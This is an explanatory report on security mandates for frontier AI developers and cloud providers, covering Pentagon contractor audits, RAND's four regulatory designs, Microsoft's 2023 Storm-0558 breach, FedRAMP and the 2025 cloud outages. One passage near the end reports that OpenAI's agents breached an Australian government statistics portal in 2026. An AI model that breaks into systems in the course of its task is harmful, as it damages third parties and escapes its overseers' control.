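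Seven of them did not enforce strong passwords, and six were slow to fix known weaknesses. In their text, the auditors name nine that failed to require a second proof of identity on some or all of their machines, but their summary gives the number as seven. RAND places that requirement in SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. At the tenth contractor, classified information sat unprotected on a commercial cloud service for almost two years.

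The sample was small and not random, so it does not show what share of all contractors fell short. The department could not know either, because its contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved the sensitive information. Contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, ranging from stolen laptops to break-ins by hackers. There is no comparable count from before the clause, so these reports do not show whether it reduced breaches.

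The audit itself changed behaviour. One contractor began requiring a second proof of identity during the audit. Another, which had complained that the measure was a financial hardship for small businesses, promised to do so by June 2019.

DoD OIG published five audits on the same subject between 2018 and 2023. It has also assisted five investigations since 2022 under a Justice Department initiative against cyber fraud, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A contractor that falsely declares compliance therefore runs some legal risk, but someone has to discover the false claim first.

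The department's longer-term answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many contractors would need a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts. That requirement was due to take effect on 10 November 2026, but in July the department suspended it and appointed a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work. The estimated cost to small businesses exceeded $7 billion.

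By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from contractors, over half of them in favour of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The contractors were not neutral, since they would have borne the cost. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also objected that CMMC relied too heavily on assessments made at a single point in time. The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

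In the meantime the department relies on self-assessments, which had worked badly before, and on evaluations led by government staff. Contractors must still protect the information, because the suspension removed only the outside check. Many seem to expect that check to return. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a vendor's survey in which most respondents had the certificate or were working towards it.

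Nobody can yet say how much outside certification would have improved security. A government that relies on private assessors also still needs staff to check them. In 2025 the inspector general concluded that the department had not properly checked whether assessment firms were eligible before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

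### Too few inspectors, or the wrong tests

Health care has the same problem on a larger scale. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million organisations that handle patients' records. Mitch and colleagues report that its enforcement office had only 60 investigators at one point, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. The office relied mainly on self-assessments at first. When it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. Breaches and complaints rose sharply between 2010 and 2023, while the number of investigators fell by 30%. These figures do not prove that HIPAA failed, because the spread of digital records gave thieves far more to steal.

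Frequent tests can also mislead. The payment card industry runs its own security standard, PCI DSS, and uses automated scans to look for weaknesses in the networks of shops and payment processors. Independent researchers found that some scanning tools regularly missed known weaknesses, so some businesses received certificates while they still had serious security holes.

### Three ways to write a requirement

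Regulators can say exactly what a company must do, say what it must achieve, or adjust their demands to the danger it poses. Mitch and colleagues call these prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements.

A prescriptive rule might specify how to encrypt a file. Auditors can check it easily, and one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that such rules were also easier to understand and follow. They work best where companies are similar, as in payment cards, where everyone handles the same kind of data. When companies differ, a single rule works badly. For example, requiring a fence around every site with dangerous chemicals makes sense for a factory, but a university is better protected by locking one laboratory than by fencing the campus. Companies may also do only what the rules require and stop thinking about threats the rules don't cover.

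An outcome-based rule lets the company choose how to meet it. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or altering model weights. A developer could then adopt a new defence without waiting for the regulator to approve it. But the company can also choose a defence that is too weak, so officials have to judge every security plan. Two competent auditors may disagree about what is enough, and reviewing plans takes far more time than checking them against a list.

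Risk-informed rules save effort by concentrating on the most dangerous companies, but they depend on measuring risk accurately. HIPAA requires organisations to assess their own risks, and small health care providers struggled because they lacked the expertise. A large company has the expertise, but it may also have a motive to rate its own risk as low. Companies cannot dispute a simple measure as easily, such as the quantity of a chemical, but it may miss dangers that do not depend on quantity.

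Most regimes mix the three. CFATS covered plants based on their quantities of chemicals, then set outcomes for those plants to meet. PCI DSS prescribes controls but lets a business use an alternative if it can show that the alternative meets the same objective.

### RAND's four designs for AI

Mitch and colleagues turn these lessons into four designs for AI.

**Enforced standards.** Congress would pass a law, and an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce would enforce it. The institute would be a stronger version of the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now evaluates models only with developers' consent. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would take the main decisions and sort developers into tiers by the number of mathematical operations used to train their models. Mitch and colleagues offer these thresholds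 as an illustration:

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan that can withstand state attackers, regular audits, break-in tests by government staff |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that meets the baseline controls, yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration of the model, baseline controls, self-certification |

The lowest tier has no lower limit, so on a literal reading a student who trained a tiny model would have to register it. Training compute can also understate what a model can do, as it did with OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. The baseline controls would roughly match SL3, and the outcomes required of top-tier developers would lie between SL3 and SL4, so even the strictest design would fall short of SL5.

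Developers would have to report a serious security incident within 72 hours, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. A company that failed an audit would get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for moderate violations and $10 million for critical ones, and fines for critical violations could grow by $5 million a day. The institute could also name the company publicly or stop it from training or deploying a frontier model.

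Fines of this size might not be enough. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which the daily fines would reach after 78 days. The hypothetical developer described earlier would have to spend $400 million on protection worth $200 million to it, a net loss of $200 million. Fines alone would persuade it to comply only if it thought it had a better-than-even chance of paying the maximum. The power to halt a model is a much greater threat, though a regulator may hesitate to use it on a product that millions of people rely on. In the older regimes, regulators have mostly reserved severe penalties for serious or repeated violations.

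**Authorisation for federal use.** The White House budget office would issue a policy, and the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, would add an AI branch to it. An accredited outside assessor would test any developer that wanted federal agencies to use its models. The authorisation would last for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and the agency could suspend or revoke it.

The required security level would depend on the data a model handles: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for secret intelligence. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, so it might be some time before any model qualified for intelligence work, unless the government ran the models on its own isolated networks.

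**Industry certification.** A consortium of developers would write the standard, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions as binding. The worst penalty would be losing the certificate and having the reasons published. Existing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could be a starting point, but none is yet large enough.

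Mitch and colleagues doubt that a consortium could enforce much without government powers, and they cite NERC and PCI DSS, the payment card standard, as evidence. NERC supports the point well, but PCI DSS is weaker evidence because card companies can enforce the standard through their own contracts. AI has no obvious counterpart to the card companies, unless cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers.

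**Voluntary cooperation.** The government would help companies that wanted it. NIST would develop technical standards with the industry, intelligence agencies would share warnings, and government hackers would test developers' defences. Developers could also get help vetting staff, as employers of transport workers already do.

Mitch and colleagues' interviewees had mixed experiences of such help. Some said that the warnings they received were not useful and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. But the work on standards would be valuable under any of the designs, because auditors cannot consistently check a control that has not been defined. When Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards, they found that several measures had no detailed standard, including ways to monitor how people interact with the weights.

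Mitch and colleagues rate the designs as follows. In the last column, "high" means a light burden.

| Design | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

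These ratings are judgements that draw on the case studies, published literature and 17 interviews from early 2025, which included few current employees of AI developers. They are also not entirely consistent, since another table in the same study lists the burden of industry certification as moderate.

The "high" rating for compliance with enforced standards deserves particular caution, because auditors found widespread failures under both HIPAA, which is a binding law, and the defence clause, which is a binding contract term. The rating is plausible only for a regime that carries out its audits, which depends on Congress paying for enough inspectors every year.

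### How far the comparison holds

Several of the older mandates followed visible damage, such as blackouts on the grid and repeated thefts of health records and card data. Regulators in those industries could study what had gone wrong and require companies to fix it. AI has few such cases, so a regulator would have to guess which failures matter most, and might require costly defences against the wrong ones.

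Chemical security is the best answer to this objection, because the government acted without waiting for a catastrophe. But the danger was easier to describe, since engineers know what a given quantity of a toxic gas does to the people nearby, whereas experts still disagree about how much harm a thief could do with a stolen model. A preventive programme can also lose political support because no disaster occurs. A single senator's objection was enough to prevent a quick renewal of CFATS.

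The comparison is also weak because AI technology changes faster. A power station or chemical plant changes little from year to year, so ten-year-old guidance could still be partly useful, whereas in AI it would describe machines and attacks that no longer exist. Mitch and colleagues worry that NIST's careful procedures may be too slow for AI, but they also warn that rushing could turn methods into standards before anyone knows which ones work best. This favours outcome-based rules for the hardest threats, and those rules need the most skilled inspectors.

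The power grid model, in which an industry regulates itself with government backing, may not suit AI either. Utilities wanted their neighbours to be careful because one company's failure could black out the rest. A theft from an AI developer mostly harms the public, and the developer's rivals might even win some of its customers. Mitch and colleagues reply that one developer's negligence could damage trust in the whole industry. That gives developers a reason to cooperate, but a weaker one than utilities have when they share a grid.

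AI should be easier to regulate in two respects. First, the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. The 60 investigators who could not keep up with a million health care organisations would amount to at least six per developer, provided the government could hire people who understand the technology. Second, the developers are rich. The Pentagon suspended outside certification because of the expense to small firms, which would matter much less to frontier developers. Expense would become a serious objection again only if the law extended far into the lower tiers.

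## The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud

The largest cloud providers can afford good security at least as easily as frontier developers can, yet in 2023 Microsoft suffered a serious breach that it could have avoided. In May and June, hackers read email on Exchange Online, its cloud email service, at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to the Chinese government.

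The fullest account of the breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts that studied major cyber incidents. Twenty organisations voluntarily gave the board evidence, including Microsoft, its main competitors and some of the victims.

### A key to almost any mailbox

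When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a short piece of data that other systems accept as proof. The identity system signs each token with a secret number called a signing key. A mail server that receives a token checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Anyone who holds the key can therefore make a token in another person's name without that person's password or second proof of identity.

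Storm-0558 had stolen such a key. Microsoft created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff had to replace consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A regulator that punished only outages would have rewarded the decision to stop replacing keys, which kept the service running but left this one valid for two more years.

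A consumer key should not have worked on organisations' accounts, but the email service accepted it because Microsoft had not properly updated some of its software. The board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

Microsoft does not know how the hackers got the key. The same group had entered its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer that could break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a system's memory saved when the system fails. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the board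 in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which flagged unusual access to mailboxes. It went off on 16 June 2023, a day after the team first saw something odd. The alert had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. The board's dates for what followed are not quite consistent. They place Microsoft's discovery of the forged tokens on 26 June, two days after it disabled the key that signed them.

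The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The State Department had paid for one, but few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of the breach from Microsoft a week after the State Department discovered it, and could not review past activity in its own mailboxes. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but later produced logs that showed access on 6 June.

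The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon, and they had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Besides the 22 organisations, the breach affected 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft believes the hackers limited themselves to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how much damage the key could have done. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. The FBI then set out to notify every account owner it had identified.

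### The board's verdict

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its best evidence is a comparison with other providers. Google records most of the tokens it issues, so its systems can reject one that it never issued. Amazon's signing keys are so narrow that each signed request can authorise only one action, and Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. The board listed eight such protections, each already used by at least one large provider, and judged that any of them would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the breach.

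The board learned about the competitors' practices largely from the competitors and does not describe testing them, which weakens the comparison. But the finding against Microsoft does not depend on the comparison, because Microsoft kept a key in service long after its planned retirement, failed to notice forged tokens, and learned of the breach from a customer.

### What a similar breach could do to an AI developer

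The board did not discuss AI developers, but a developer that rents computing power also relies on its provider to decide which requests are genuine. Suppose a developer lets only 30 engineers access its model weights and requires them to sign in with a hardware device. A hacker who can forge the provider's tokens can pose as one of those engineers without signing in. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action may not help, since the hacker can forge a second token.

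The key stolen from Microsoft might not have given the hackers access to model weights. They used it only on email. According to the board, it could also have opened other Microsoft applications and outside companies' applications that trusted Microsoft's identity system, but the board does not mention the kind of rented servers that hold model weights. Still, a developer's email and shared documents contain research know-how and sometimes passwords, which a thief could use to get closer to the weights.

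Protections that do not depend on the provider's identity system would still work. For example, the hardware cap on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard slows every copy, regardless of who appears to be requesting it. Detecting the intruder is harder because the developer needs the provider's logs. The developer could ask for them in its contract, but even the US government, an enormous customer, had to pay extra for the log that exposed the 2023 breach. A mandate that applied only to AI developers would not have covered any of Microsoft's mistakes.

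### FedRAMP, step by step

Microsoft's government cloud did already have to meet a security standard. Under FedRAMP, a service usually goes through these steps:

1. The provider applies at a low, moderate or high impact level, depending on how much harm a breach could do. The high level is for data whose loss could have severe or catastrophic effects. Higher levels require more controls, many of them from the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on.
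2. The provider hires an outside assessor, accredited by the programme, to test the service.
3. A federal agency that wants the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. It can then start using the service.
4. FedRAMP's own staff review the evidence. If they authorise the service, other agencies can rely on that decision and skip most of the work.
5. The provider keeps looking for weaknesses and fixing them, and reports on its progress.

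The 2023 hackers got into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, according to a March 2026 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. FedRAMP had authorised GCC before the breach. A more secure version, GCC High, was still under review, but the Justice Department had approved it in early 2020 for its own use.

### Five years of questions about GCC High

ProPublica reconstructed the review of GCC High from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. FedRAMP's staff began in April 2020 by asking for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said that producing them for the whole product was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper that left out the details they wanted. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely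 provided such diagrams. Microsoft's representative replied that there was no standard for drawing them. The company maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation.

A cloud provider chooses and pays its outside assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to avoid offending its client. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine.

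FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft objected, and so did the Justice Department, which already depended on the product. A new team took over in 2024 and managed to examine only two of its many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it. Microsoft says that it has met the conditions.

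ProPublica's account shows that the review failed, but it doesn't show that hackers got into GCC High. FedRAMP's reviewers asked reasonable questions for years, but agencies started using the product before the reviewers got answers, and by then rejecting it was no longer practical. If agencies adopt an AI model before its security review is finished, the reviewers may likewise be unable to reject it.

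In 2025 the Trump administration cut FedRAMP to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, its lowest in a decade. The remaining staff concentrate on authorising services quickly, and the programme has announced record numbers of authorisations. The White House said in 2024 that FedRAMP must be capable of rigorous reviews, but the General Services Administration, which runs it, has since told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. It also said that reforms had strengthened oversight. People who have worked for the programme described it as little more than a rubber stamp.

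This weakens RAND's proposal for an AI branch of FedRAMP, which would need staff who can recognise and reject poor assessments. Agencies often lack such staff.

### Does the breach support a mandate?

Supporters of a mandate can argue that commercial pressure failed. Microsoft had more than a billion customers and strong reason to protect its reputation, yet it neglected its keys and charged extra for logs that customers needed to protect themselves. Its customers also had trouble punishing it. GCC High continued to spread through the government after the breach, partly because replacing it is costly and difficult.

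But Google, Amazon and Oracle sold to the same market and adopted better protections without being forced to. Google rebuilt its identity system after hackers broke into the company in 2009. Commercial pressure or the memory of an attack was evidently enough for some providers. The case for a duty is therefore strongest where it would make the slowest company adopt protections its competitors already use. Such a rule carries little technical risk because those competitors have shown that the protections work at scale, which is not yet true of much of SL5.

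Opponents can point out that the government had authorised the service the hackers broke into. They can argue that complying with standards does not make a company secure, and may even divert effort from defence to paperwork. The board partly agreed, finding that the government's standards did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens, so a provider could pass the review with the same weakness that Storm-0558 exploited.

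That shows a gap in this standard, but it doesn't show that standards are useless. A rule requiring providers to replace their signing keys automatically would probably have retired the 2016 key in time. The need for such a rule was foreseeable, since the attacks of 2009 had already shown that hackers were targeting identity systems. But the rule still did not exist 14 years later, which suggests that official standards can lag well behind the practices of the best companies.

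The board's 25 recommendations do not fully support either side. The board did not ask Congress for a new law, and most of its recommendations are for companies to act voluntarily. But it still saw a role for government standards. It asked NIST to add protections for identity systems to its catalogue, and FedRAMP to re-examine old authorisations of widely used services and require providers to supply logs free of charge. It also wanted CISA to check every year which protections the large providers had adopted, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer. Publishing the results would put pressure on providers without fines and give customers better information than a certificate does.

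Microsoft has changed a good deal without a new law. It disabled the stolen key, fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys within about two weeks of the State Department's call. It stopped reserving detailed logs for premium customers, and in November 2023 it announced a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, a board member who was then a senior official at the National Security Agency, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he saw "significant effort" to modernise old systems.

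But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into sensitive corporate email accounts. The group also reached some of Microsoft's source code. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers based in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, and Microsoft then stopped using them for that work. Several of the changes came only after a customer, a journalist or an investigator had exposed the problem, which favours inspection and disclosure over long lists of required controls. These events don't show whether Microsoft is safer now than in 2023.

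### Losing the investigators

The United States no longer has the board that produced most of this evidence. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had entered at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The department said it wanted to eliminate "the misuse of resources" and invited the former members to reapply, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). A former member predicted in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that any successors would probably have to start the inquiry from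 scratch.

That May, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

Without the board's questions, Microsoft's customers might have gone on believing that the company knew how the hackers got the key. Regulators would also have had less reason to add key management to their standards. Journalists can do some of this investigation, as ProPublica did, but they depend on leaks and willing witnesses, and ProPublica's account of GCC High appeared more than a year after the authorisation.

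The old board had completed only three reviews by April 2024, and it depended on companies to cooperate. Its founding order gave little guidance on which incidents deserved a review, according to Lawfare, a legal and security publication. Lawfare recommended clearer criteria and steady work for the staff between inquiries. US transport safety investigators, for example, track whether anyone has followed their earlier recommendations.

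Incidents at AI developers now leave outsiders even more dependent on the company involved. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that frontier developers largely control the investigation when their own models attack someone. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, notified his government on 10 September by writing to a general email inbox.

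Senator Ed Markey's bill, which Johnson describes, would create a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses. The board would not assign legal blame, which might make companies more candid. But it would mainly review attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it probably would not cover a breach by human hackers like Storm-0558. Senator Mark Warner's milder bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would let companies and researchers voluntarily report AI security and safety incidents to NIST in confidence. Microsoft took four months to publicly correct an error it had already admitted privately to the Cyber Safety Review Board, so a voluntary scheme would probably miss some of the facts that other companies most need.

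## The October 2025 cloud outages and AI's dependence on a few US firms

Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, each had a major outage in October 2025, ten days apart. Amazon's lasted about 14 and a half hours and Microsoft's more than eight, and neither involved an attacker. Both companies published detailed explanations, which show how a single fault can disrupt thousands of organisations at once and why it would be hard to write a rule that prevents this.

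### How Amazon's database lost its address

Amazon's outage began late on 19 October, Pacific time, in its northern Virginia data centres. Computers find one another online through DNS, a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automated system that updated the directory for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. One program wrote plans listing the current addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, applied those plans, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

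That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was up to date, but before it applied that plan, another copy applied a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy deleted old plans, as it was designed to do, including the one now in use. The directory then had no address for the database, and the automation could not repair the empty record.

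Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then other systems were failing. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it collapsed under the load when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several fixes over nearly two hours before starting the restarts that worked. Later, automatic health checks rejected machines that were working. Customers had trouble starting new machines until early afternoon, although machines they had already started kept running.

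Converge Digest counts more than 75 affected Amazon services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build AI models. AWS's report names no AI service, but SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that the outage cut off users' access to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and other services, and affected Amazon's assistant Alexa+. Perplexity's chief executive blamed AWS, according to Reuters' *Many websites, apps go dark as Amazon's cloud unit reports global outage* (2025). OpenAI also reported disruptions, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025).

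ChatGPT's place on that list is surprising, because OpenAI doesn't rely primarily on Amazon for computing. Its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a project that estimates who holds the world's AI chips. But a chatbot also needs ordinary software, for example to sign users in and store their conversations, and it can go down while all its AI chips keep running. Knowing where a developer rents its chips is therefore not enough to tell which companies' faults can take its service offline.

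### How a bad change passed Microsoft's checks

Microsoft's outage on 29 October began in Azure Front Door, a service that receives internet traffic at more than 210 sites and forwards it to customers' applications. Customers often change their settings, and each change used to reach every site within about ten minutes. Microsoft sent changes to a few sites first and let them spread only if those sites stayed healthy.

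*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), an account by three Microsoft managers, explains why this failed. A sequence of changes, made under two versions of the control software, produced settings that the servers could not handle. The servers crashed only later, during a clean-up step, so the settings passed every check and spread worldwide. The settings also became part of the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. A crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

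The websites of Capital One, Alaska Airlines and Costco went down. Microsoft's list of affected services, reposted in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, includes Azure Databricks, a platform for data analysis and AI, and Microsoft Copilot for Security, an AI assistant for network defenders. An outage can therefore weaken security too, because defenders lose some of their tools.

Microsoft's explanation changed. Its first review, which InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes, blamed a software defect that let the change bypass the safety checks. By December, Tiwari and colleagues said the change had gone through the checks and passed. A rule against bypassing checks would address the failure described in the first explanation but not the second. It would also have helped on 9 October, when Microsoft's engineers overrode the same safeguards during a manual clean-up and caused a smaller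 outage, mainly in Europe and Africa.

### What a rule about outages could require

Both companies had the usual safeguards. Amazon had spare copies of its software in separate places, and Microsoft had gradual rollouts, health checks and an emergency backup. An auditor with a checklist would probably have passed both. Amazon's safeguard even caused its fault, when two of the spare copies interfered with each other.

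Microsoft had a similar problem on 29 September 2026, when requests to its Azure OpenAI Service failed intermittently for about six hours in one Swedish region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a planned update cleared stored data at a busy time, and traffic to a supporting service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Health checks then kept restarting the overloaded machines, leaving fewer to handle the traffic. A standard that only required automated health checks would not have prevented this.

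Recovery is a better target for regulation. A regulator could set a maximum recovery time for the most important services and require providers to rehearse recovery, although they can rehearse only for failures they have thought of. Tiwari and colleagues consider ten minutes or so a practical target for restoring Azure Front Door, and Microsoft planned to reach it by March 2026. Amazon might have recovered sooner if it had practised restarting its server-management software after a collapse, and it now plans to test that process regularly.

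A rule against outages could also make security worse. After its October outage, Microsoft slowed its rollouts so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. These changes include firewall rules, so a customer under attack had to wait longer for a new defence to take effect. Microsoft had blocked such changes for about a week after the outage. It expected to return to nearly its old speed in 2026 by having an isolated program on each server test new settings first. A regulator that looked only at outages might have approved of the slower rollouts without noticing that they delayed customers' defences.

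### Who sells cloud services and who owns AI computing

The measured concentration of cloud computing depends on whether one counts spending or chips. Spending covers everything businesses rent, from email storage to payroll systems, so it gives a rough idea of how much ordinary activity depends on a provider.

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61%. Their combined share was 63% a year earlier and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has therefore barely changed in three years, although Google has gained share and Amazon has lost some.

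Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and increasingly so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The estimates are based on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports, and do not cover every owner. The 71% includes Meta, which has no cloud business, so it is not a share of the rental market.

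Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together were probably using less than half of the world's total supply of these chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The rest do other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025. The table gives these estimates in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent and lists where each developer gets its computing.

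| Developer | Computing used (90% range) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.2) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.5) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.6) | Its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6 to 0.7) | Mostly its own data centres |

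A mandate that covered only cloud providers would reach most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It would largely miss Meta and might miss SpaceXAI, depending on how the law defined a provider. That definition is becoming harder to write because SpaceX now rents computing to Anthropic and Google, and Synergy has begun to count Anthropic as a seller of cloud services, with 2% of the market.

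### Providers that invest in their customers

The largest cloud providers also own parts of the developers that rent from them. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's biggest investors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at a mid-to-high-teens percentage, based on estimates from public filings. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment. It also sells its cloud customers access to Anthropic's model, Claude.

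These ownership stakes give a provider an extra reason to protect the developer it hosts. In the earlier invented example, where a theft cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, a provider that owned 16% of the developer would bear about $320 million of the developer's loss, on top of any damage to its own reputation. It would still have no financial reason to care about most of the $20 billion.

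Amazon, Google and SpaceX develop their own AI models while hosting Anthropic's, so Anthropic needs some assurance that a rival will not look at its weights or research. Contracts can forbid this, but an independent audit would give developers better evidence that a provider complies.

In turn, Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion, based on its October filing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like. So if an Amazon outage takes Claude offline, Anthropic could lose customers at once but may have to keep paying Amazon, depending on its contract.

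### Spreading the work and building data centres

Developers can reduce their dependence on any one provider by renting from several, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Suppose a provider is down 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. If a developer adds a second provider that fails equally often but independently, and either can carry the full load, both will be down at the same time for about two minutes a year.

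Storing a model's weights with two cloud providers instead of one increases the risk of theft. If each provider has a 1% chance a year of letting a thief copy the weights, the total risk is almost 2%. A developer that spreads its work across providers to avoid outages therefore needs better security at every site to be as safe from theft as before.

The protection against outages is also weaker than the example suggests. To keep running when one provider fails, a developer would need enough idle chips at the second, which is very expensive. Software written for Google's chips also needs changes before it runs well on Amazon's. And providers may depend on one another. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents some computing from smaller cloud companies and re-rents it to its own customers, so a developer with two contracts could find that both rely on the same data center.

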